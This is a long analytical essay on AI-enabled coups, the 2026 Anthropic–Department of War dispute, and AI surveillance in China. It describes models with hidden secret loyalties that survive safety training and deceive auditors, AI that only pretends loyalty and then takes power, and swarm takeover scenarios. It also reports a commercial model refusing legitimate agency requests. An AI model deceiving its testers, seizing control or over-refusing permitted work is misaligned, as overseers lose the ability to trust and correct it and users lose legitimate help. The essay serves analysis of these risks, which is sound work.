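Only one person in this story intends a coup. In a variant set in 2030, the plotter is Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government project to build superintelligence. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House, and the generals can't call them off.

Other paths skip some of these steps. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over military robots even if nobody had designed them to be disloyal, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same flawed software. A company with automated factories could also build an army of tiny drones when the government tried to break it up. This path doesn't require existing military robots, but it does require a huge private industry that nobody has stopped in time.

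The main path depends heavily on steps 2 to 4, and there is some experimental evidence about them. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that such deception can persist through safety training, which is meant to remove bad behaviour. A model that behaves well after ordinary safety training may therefore still have a hidden goal. Other researchers have started to develop alignment audits, in which investigators try to find out whether a model has one.

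It is less clear whether anyone could hide a secret loyalty in a major product. As of April 2025, Forethought judged that the deception in existing models was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it took so much technical work that a company's staff would probably notice. More capable AI could make secret loyalties easier both to plant and to detect. Forethought worries that auditors would have worse AI than the company they were auditing, or wouldn't get to see the training data and the inside of the model. The sleeper-agent experiments don't show that a loyalty could survive several generations of models, each with a new design and new tests.

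### Rivals, governments and the AI itself

A plotter's lead over rival companies may be short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a typical answer was that the company would be three months ahead and would give up only one of those months to develop its AI more safely.

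A three-month lead could still be large if AI research had become much faster. At ten times today's speed, it would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. But armies take years to buy and deploy new weapons, however clever the designs are. A company with that lead might plant a secret loyalty in its models, but by the time those models were running an army, its rivals would probably have AI good enough to look for it. The rivals could only look if somebody gave them access to the models, so Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several independent projects.

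The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubts that a new model could give anyone a decisive advantage. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cites the capital a new model requires, its relatively slow improvement during training, and how smooth progress has been so far. The economics blogger noahpinion, however, thought in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the business of making and renting out models. He contrasted this with the economist Jason Furman's description of the leading edge of AI as "fiercely competitive". Even two companies could check each other, as long as they didn't share an owner or a government project.

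If powerful AI spread quickly to everyone, exclusive access would be even harder to keep. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country in which everyone had the same capabilities. However, companies are unlikely to release AI that is superhuman at hacking or weapons design, because terrorists and hostile states could use it too. The report recommends sharing strategic advice widely but giving the dangerous capabilities only to several trusted bodies that can watch one another. Wide access also does little to stop a leader who already commands loyal robots, because citizens with equally capable AI would still have no army.

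A company that plots a coup also has to get past its own government. The blogger thezvi complained in *AI #175* in 2026 that the US government had set a precedent for ordering models offline at 90 minutes' notice, and for using export controls on them. If his account is right, the government can easily interrupt a company that depends on data centres, electricity and legal permission, at least until the company has its own weapons. This makes a coup by a chief executive less likely. But the government can also use the threat of a shutdown to pressure a company into cooperating, which may make a coup by a president more likely.

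The AI also might not hand the state over to the plotter after seizing it. The last section described the general tradeoff between control and misuse. A coup is an especially risky test of control because the plotter has to put a large part of the armed forces under systems that nobody has tried in a real seizure of power. A secret loyalty makes the problem worse, because the plotter has deliberately built AI that deceives the people who test it. He has to trust that it isn't deceiving him as well, and his own tests may not detect it if it is.

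Forethought accepts that someone might attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. Disobedience would deter the plotter only if he could see it. So the AI's disloyalty would change who ends up in charge more than it would protect everyone else.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government without a human plotter as early as 2027, and could succeed. Steckler (2026) replies in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much harder than many suggest, and considers a military takeover by rogue AI unlikely. His argument is less reassuring about takeovers led by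 people, because a head of state already commands an army.

### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes target particular steps toward a coup. AI should follow the law, and AI that does research should refuse to plant secret loyalties. Some developers already have rules against their models helping with illegitimate power grabs. Different teams should control different stages of development, and more than one person should review the code. After training, the company should compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several safe places, so anyone can later check whether the model has been altered. This would catch only tampering after training. To detect a loyalty planted during training, auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the inside of the model.

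Military AI should have several suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that people should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

A leader who wants power could remove these protections first, which Forethought calls a real risk, but it gives several reasons to expect them to help anyway. A government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and people who would lose influence if a safeguard were removed may resist. Safeguards that add little burden are harder to get rid of, because nobody can plausibly blame them for slowing down the work. Many leaders may be willing to take power if it were easy, but not to spend years preparing for it. Finally, nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power,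 so even today's leaders have a reason to want limits on whoever that turns out to be.

The point about opportunists is probably the strongest. Safeguards that deny less determined people an easy chance to seize power are useful even if they wouldn't stop a determined plotter. The point about contracts seems weaker, because a government that can order a supplier's models offline can use that power to renegotiate.

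Torges explains why some protections are more likely to be adopted than others by comparing military AI to nuclear weapons, which also put overwhelming force under the control of a few people. Nuclear states use codes to verify orders, and they limit how much of the force any one compromised part can reach. Commanders like both measures because these protect their control. Rules that let a second person veto an order, or let subordinates refuse an illegal one, would do the most to stop a coup from the top. But they restrict the commander, who usually has to agree to them and often resists.

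In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, which doesn't require the commander to restrict himself. A legislature with its own capable AI might at least notice that the president's robots put his orders above the law, although noticing would not be enough if the robots were already in place.

### What the 23% estimate means

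*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem.

On these numbers, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving the leader of an AI company, such as a chief executive with a secretly loyal army, add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

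The 23% differs from the chance of a coup because the rulers of an autocracy that overtook the democracies could gain control of the future without overthrowing anyone at home. They would already control the state. The 23% also differs somewhat from the chance of an existential catastrophe, because fewer than 25 people with unlimited power might ruin the future but might, with great luck, give much of that power back.

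Nonplus warns that the ranges are wide and the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't add data. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, since it depends mostly on who has an army and who can stop whom.

The two conditions also matter a lot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both hold. They then contribute 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.092, or about 9 percentage points, to the overall chance that so few people end up in control. If *x* is the chance of that outcome when at least one condition fails, the overall chance is

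0.092 + 0.60*x*.

The estimate gives no value for *x*. If *x* were 5%, a number invented here for illustration, the total would be about 12%. The value of *x* could be lower, because without superintelligence a small group would have a weaker tool, and without alignment the AI might end up in control instead. But *x* isn't zero, since a group might seize power with less capable AI.

People disagree strongly about whether the alignment condition will hold. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Christiano and Wiblin are far more worried. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks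 none of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet. A reader who agrees with Garriga-Alonso and also expects superintelligence should adjust the 23% very little. One who agrees with Christiano should discount it heavily, but only because they expect something at least as bad.

### The six questions

1. **Who acts?** It could be the head of an AI company, an officer or a head of state. Forethought's most elaborate story is about secret loyalties planted inside an AI project, but nonplus's numbers point to heads of government.

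2. **Why would they do it?** They want power, or they fear what somebody else would do with it, as Reeves does. The plan might come late. A president may want obedient AI simply because officials are slow, and discover afterwards what else it makes possible. Nobody in the scenario has to want mass death.

3. **What does AI add?** It replaces the people who might have refused, and it can make the remaining ones believe that resistance has already failed. The second of these needs no robots.

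4. **Which obstacles must fail?** For a company, they include rival projects, auditors, the armed forces' own tests and the government. A head of state has fewer to overcome, because he starts with legal authority over the army and may be able to pressure the companies. In both cases the AI has to stay obedient after it has won.

5. **What makes the result worldwide and permanent?** A coup wins one country. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and the others would have every reason to resist. Forethought therefore needs another premise, that very fast progress in AI gives the leading country extreme dominance over the rest. Under that premise a coup in the United States, or perhaps later in China, could lead to control of the world, while one almost anywhere else could not. The rulers might then replace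 even their closest allies with AI and use it to pursue their goals indefinitely, though how long such a regime would last is a separate question.

6. **How capable must the AI be?** To fool officers through a hacked adviser, plotters would mainly need an unusual advantage in hacking and an army that trusted the adviser. To replace the army they would need AI that surpasses human experts in several fields and can also run robots reliably. To turn a national coup into lasting control of the world, they would probably need something close to superintelligence, or a lead that no other country could close.

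## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

A government that wants AI for its military usually has to buy it from a company, and the company may object to some of the uses. This happened in early 2026, when the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The government then tried to exclude the company from all federal work, and by December 2026 two courts had issued opposing rulings on the government's measures.

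### The contract and the two refused uses

The two sides agree on most of what happened before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

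Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

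Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not reject autonomous weapons on principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital, and thought that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on improving the AI's reliability, but the Department had not accepted.

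Amodei did reject mass domestic surveillance on principle, though he supported using AI for lawful intelligence work abroad. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of every American's life. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives little protection against such surveillance.

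### From a deadline to a ban

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that none of the Department's many other suppliers had ever raised such concerns. According to Judge Lin, he then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

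Fortune (2026) reported that the Department offered new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either use. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He acknowledged that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the transition.

President Trump announced the next day that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. His statement, read literally, would have stopped a company that made aircraft parts for the military from using Claude to write its advertisements.

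The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". Lin found it hard to reconcile this with Michael's claim that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. In April, several agencies also began working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws in software.

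Anthropic expected the ban to cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Department, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures. A supplier with less money might have given in, and other suppliers could see what refusing might cost them.

### Two courts and two laws

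Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Department had used two different laws against it. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott, and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had punished it for its public criticism. She agreed that the Department could choose its own suppliers.

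In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Department's other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtained vital AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

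The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

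Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws, but the courts also read the government's motives differently. Lin relied on Michael's memo, which says the risk grew because Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. The majority in Washington thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. The memo lists both reasons, so it gives some support to each account. The timing also supports Lin's account, because the restrictions had been in force for two years before anyone in the government called them a security risk.

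Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

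At the start of December, the Department was removing Claude as a security risk. It could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Department, but the rest of the government could still use Anthropic's products. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that officials had planned to move all classified AI work off Claude by October. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved government cybersecurity teams.

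### Whether a supplier should have a say

The government's best argument is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that an army faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make such a call would make military operations hard to plan.

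This argument is stronger if AI-enabled coups are a serious risk. A company that decides what an army's AI will refuse to do has some power over the army. Anthropic stated its limits openly, but another company might hide its own, as in Forethought's scenario of secret loyalty. If a government accepts one supplier's limits because they seem wise, it may find it harder to reject the next supplier's.

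Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. It didn't ask to approve military operations, and Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions. The Department would have needed the phone call Michael complained about only to go beyond the contract. A promise to use AI lawfully again raises the question of whose interpretation of the law counts, which courts can be slow to settle. Anthropic waited about six months for a final ruling from the trial court.

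The two uses that Anthropic refused could also make it easier for a government to abuse its power. Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who can disobey, and automated surveillance would remove much of the labour needed to watch a whole population. A supplier that declines to provide either is a little like an officer who won't carry out an order, except that it refuses in advance and for every copy of its AI.

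Anthropic had support from people who might have been expected to oppose it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for it in Washington, as did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

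The government's argument seems to justify ending the contract, but it doesn't justify the boycott, because an army can keep control of its own operations without stopping its suppliers from buying office software. Still, Anthropic's argument doesn't show that companies are well suited to set these limits, since a company's policies, owners or chief executive can change. A law against mass domestic surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and the government too, although a government determined to have that power could ignore the law or try to repeal it.

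### What a rival agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department on the day of the ban. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his opinion is weak evidence without the text of the contract.

OpenAI describes its terms differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said in July that its contracts with the Department ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, the first two limits are close to what Anthropic asked for.

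If that description is accurate, the Department accepted from OpenAI roughly the terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. OpenAI's bans may forbid only what the law already forbids, or may leave the Department to decide what counts as surveillance. The Department may also have cared more about Anthropic's public defiance than about the terms, as Lin concluded. The explanation matters for the future because a ban that the customer interprets for itself is a much weaker check than one that a court can enforce.

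Employees also put some pressure on companies, and their requests matter most while a company still needs its engineers. More than 100 Google workers asked chief scientist Jeff Dean for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppliers' refusals are a weak barrier when a government has several to choose from. Suppose four companies could each do a job, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government would find a willing supplier about 59% of the time. Punishing the first company that refuses makes the others less likely to follow it. Forethought recommends having several suppliers as protection against a plot inside a company, but this also makes it easier for a government to get around a company's objections.

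### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions on the Department's version of Claude were purely contractual, so they forbade certain uses without making them impossible. The company couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It also couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if officials had secretly broken the agreement.

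A model can also be trained to refuse even when nobody at the company is watching. The majority in Washington feared that this kind of limit might cause a critical defence system that relied on Claude to "fail to engage". Lin's findings don't rule this out, because a company that can't change a model after delivery can still train it differently beforehand. But the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands.

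The documented refusals were much less dramatic. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model built to be cautious may refuse a scientist with a good reason for asking as well as someone who means harm.

Both companies also have rules about power in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still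 hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The strictest rule, which no instruction can override, forbids helping with attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, has no such detailed account of legitimacy. It says that nobody should use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that OpenAI will not allow uses that undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. These rules cover some of what a would-be dictator would need, but they are less clear about a coup in which the plotters only need to win over a few generals and don't act against the public until they have taken power.

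Anthropic's constitution applies to its general models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it. This is a large gap, because a military model is an obvious candidate for specialisation and is the kind a head of state planning a coup would most want to use.

A written rule is also no evidence that a model will follow it. The dispute produced no figures on how often Claude, or any other model, refuses to help someone take power illegitimately. Lin describes tests in which evaluators give Claude prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people, but she reports no refusal rates. A useful test would have officials ask for help with parts of a plot, such as a list of officers who might resist, without stating the purpose. It would also include similar requests with innocent purposes, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the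 first set but be useless for legitimate military work.

The September ruling may discourage companies from building such refusals into military models. A trained refusal is harder for a government to ignore than a contract clause, but under the majority's reading it can also be a reason to exclude the supplier. A company that wants military business may therefore put the limits only in the contract.

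Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, but it does little to settle this. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These checks could help reveal a secret loyalty. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Checks on companies also don't stop a government from pressing a company to drop its limits.

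### What the case can say about a seizure of power

The dispute was about who could set limits in advance. The Department asked for lawful uses, and nobody was attempting a coup. The dispute therefore can't show whether a company would recognise a plot, whether its AI would refuse to take part in one, or how a government would behave if it meant to ignore the courts. The agencies complied with Lin's order for months while they appealed against it, which a government in the middle of a coup would have little reason to do.

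The case is most relevant to the fourth of the six questions, which obstacles must fail. Anthropic's refusal kept its AI from two uses, but the Department could turn to other suppliers. The courts limited the government more by stopping the wider boycott, though they left it free to exclude a supplier that wouldn't accept its terms. On the first question, who acts, the dispute supports the view that a head of government starts with advantages that a company's chief executive lacks, including control of contracts worth billions.

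It also partly answers the sixth question, how capable the AI must be. Amodei thought existing AI was good enough to make mass surveillance a serious danger, but not reliable enough to choose targets on its own. If he is right, AI could help a government watch its people well before it could replace soldiers.

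## Surveillance in China and the prospect of a permanent dictatorship

Chinese police forces have bought facial recognition since at least 2013, so China is a good place to study the effects of AI surveillance. The evidence suggests that it helps prevent protests. Making a dictatorship permanent would take much more, because protests are not the main threat to most dictators.

### How dictators lose power

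*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) argues that every dictator has to control the population and share power with the elites who help him rule. The elites are the greater danger. About two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed roughly 44% of all dictators or more (2/3 × 2/3), while revolts, foreign invasions and other unconstitutional means removed about 22% at most.

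These figures are for individual rulers, but a regime can survive the loss of its ruler. The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power for half a century since Mao Zedong's death. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that most people since the first settled communities have lived under autocracy, and that dictatorships still rule about 40% of the world's countries. Dictatorships can therefore be common and last for decades without AI, but whether AI could make a particular regime permanent is an open question.

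### What facial recognition does to unrest

The most careful evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from the world's news. They also searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies, such as police departments, bought from facial-recognition companies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

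Police in China bought more AI technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a large city or similar district) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

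A correlation like this can mislead, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with a police department's software budget. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. When the researchers used only the unrest that the weather predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

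It is harder to measure whether the technology then reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. So the study asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets brings out fewer of them where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, the model is

*U* = *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*W* + *β*₃(*W* × *A*),

where *U* is unrest, *A* is the stock of police AI up to the previous quarter and *W* is the unrest that the weather predicts. The effect of the weather is then *β*₂ + *β*₃*A*. The estimates were 0.918 for *β*₂ and −0.227 for *β*₃. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI (*A* = 0), the effect is 0.918, and in one with a stock one standard deviation larger it is 0.691, about a quarter less. Adding cameras to the AI cut it by about half, although cameras alone did nothing detectable.

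Beraja and colleagues tested other explanations, including the possibility that prefectures that buy AI are simply better governed. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't significantly weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did past unrest. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

The 95% confidence interval for *β*₃ runs from about −0.45 to almost zero, so the true reduction could be nearly half or almost nothing. Adjusting for population gives slightly larger reductions, with intervals that exclude zero, but the estimates are no more precise. AI in hospitals and schools had an estimated effect of −0.044, and a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that the difference between them could be due to chance. Although the weather is outside anyone's control, officials chose where to buy AI, so some unmeasured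 difference between prefectures might explain part of the result.

State control of the news is a fairly small problem for the unrest counts, because Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone and the counts closely matched those from Radio Free Asia, an outside broadcaster. The kind of unrest counted matters more, since a protest that a thunderstorm can prevent is probably not the kind that brings down a government. Beraja and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

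### The system in Xinjiang

The main analysis leaves out contracts with provincial governments, which signed almost 40% of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, the western region where surveillance has gone furthest. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines surveillance there. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that connects police and other officials to a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. With help from a security company in Berlin, it reverse engineered the app to see what the program looks for.

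The platform combines data from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. It flags anyone whose behaviour it classes as suspicious, such as using more electricity than normal or using someone else's phone. Officials then investigate, and Human Rights Watch reports that they send some of those flagged to political education camps. Experts cited by the UN estimated that the camps held as many as a million people. The wider campaign of repression affected 13 million Turkic Muslims.

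None of this required very capable AI. People did much of the work, staffing checkpoints, visiting homes and typing in what they found. The app also doesn't show that the platform could predict who would resist the state. A government that detains a large part of a population will suppress much of the resistance even if it picks its prisoners almost at random.

Some Chinese surveillance was partly a bluff. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes police glasses that could identify a person only if he stood still for several seconds, and billboards that seemed to recognise jaywalkers automatically but relied on staff who sorted through photographs. The technology has improved since then. Such exaggeration helps a government because people who believe they are being watched may stay at home rather than protest. But bluff probably explains only part of the effect of surveillance on unrest, because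 cameras, the part of the system that people can see, had no detectable effect without the software.

Other countries use the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites reports that London's police have trialled live facial recognition and that the technology has spread through Russia's subways.

### What language models could add

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help the police find people who are thinking of organising a protest, whereas facial recognition can only identify those who attend. This could matter a lot in China, where a 2013 study by the political scientist Gary King and two colleagues found that censors allow criticism of the government but silence "collective expression". A filter that looks for forbidden words can't easily distinguish an angry complaint from a plan to gather in a public square, since both may use the same words. A language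 model often can, and it could check more private messages than any government has the staff to read.

The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before such models were common, so the study can't show how much they add. A similar study could compare districts before and after their police start using the models, and would need to count false alarms as well as protests.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 is plotting against the government in a country of a billion, and that a model correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 plotters, along with about 10 million innocent people, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged would be plotters. The list would be nearly useless to a government that wanted to arrest only plotters, but one willing to treat people as the authorities in Xinjiang did might use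 it anyway, despite the expense of locking up 10 million workers.

### The argument that a regime could last forever

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and fell in 1991. China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

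Caplan concludes that a regime lasts if it can find successors who believe in it as much as the founders did. But if a totalitarian state with free neighbours shuts out foreign influence, it falls dangerously far behind its rivals, and if it doesn't, its future leaders see how other people live and lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore most fears any technology that solves the problem of succession and any move towards world government.

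Caplan later gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). He admits that this involves guesswork, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower. Humanity could also recover from some of the regimes that Caplan has in mind, since a thousand years is only a millionth of the billion years that Bostrom supposed the Earth might stay habitable.

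Permanence is a demanding standard. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 2% chance of ending in any given year, 1.4% from insiders and 0.6% from everything else. It would last 50 years on average. If AI eliminated the risk from insiders, the average would rise to about 167 years, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need to reduce its total risk to about 1 in 1.4 million per year. To make a regime permanent, AI would therefore have to keep blocking almost every way that regimes end.

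Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains how AI might do this. It relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Lukas Finnveden, one of the writers of Forethought's report on coups, had earlier made a similar argument with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A regime would proceed roughly as follows:

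1. It writes a constitution that sets out its goals, and builds an AGI that understands it and has the power to enforce it.
2. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
3. It lets other AI systems learn and change as the world does, but regularly reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

The result would be a little like a supreme court that could ask the dead founders what they meant and had to accept their answers. Values usually drift because each generation misunderstands some of what its predecessors believed and disagrees with some of the rest, but a digital copy can stay exactly the same.

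Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. If each of five copies had a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and the regime replaced any that it lost, all five would be destroyed in the same year only about once in 10 billion years (0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). This assumes that the risks are independent, but a war, a computer virus or a flaw in the original could affect every copy at once.

The essay adds that rulers might live indefinitely, either through medicine or as digital minds, and might choose the values of the beings who come after them. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never change their beliefs. The essay expresses little confidence that all this will happen, but it puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. None of this exists yet, and the evidence from China is about much simpler tools.

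### Coups, revolts and succession

Facial recognition on the streets does little to stop a coup. To prevent one, a ruler has to watch his own generals and ministers, but the people who run that surveillance are insiders too. A disloyal security chief who can read every minister's messages can find out who else is unhappy and leave his own name out of his reports to the ruler. AI might make this problem worse by giving fewer people access to more information, as the shift in Chinese police hiring towards desk work suggests.

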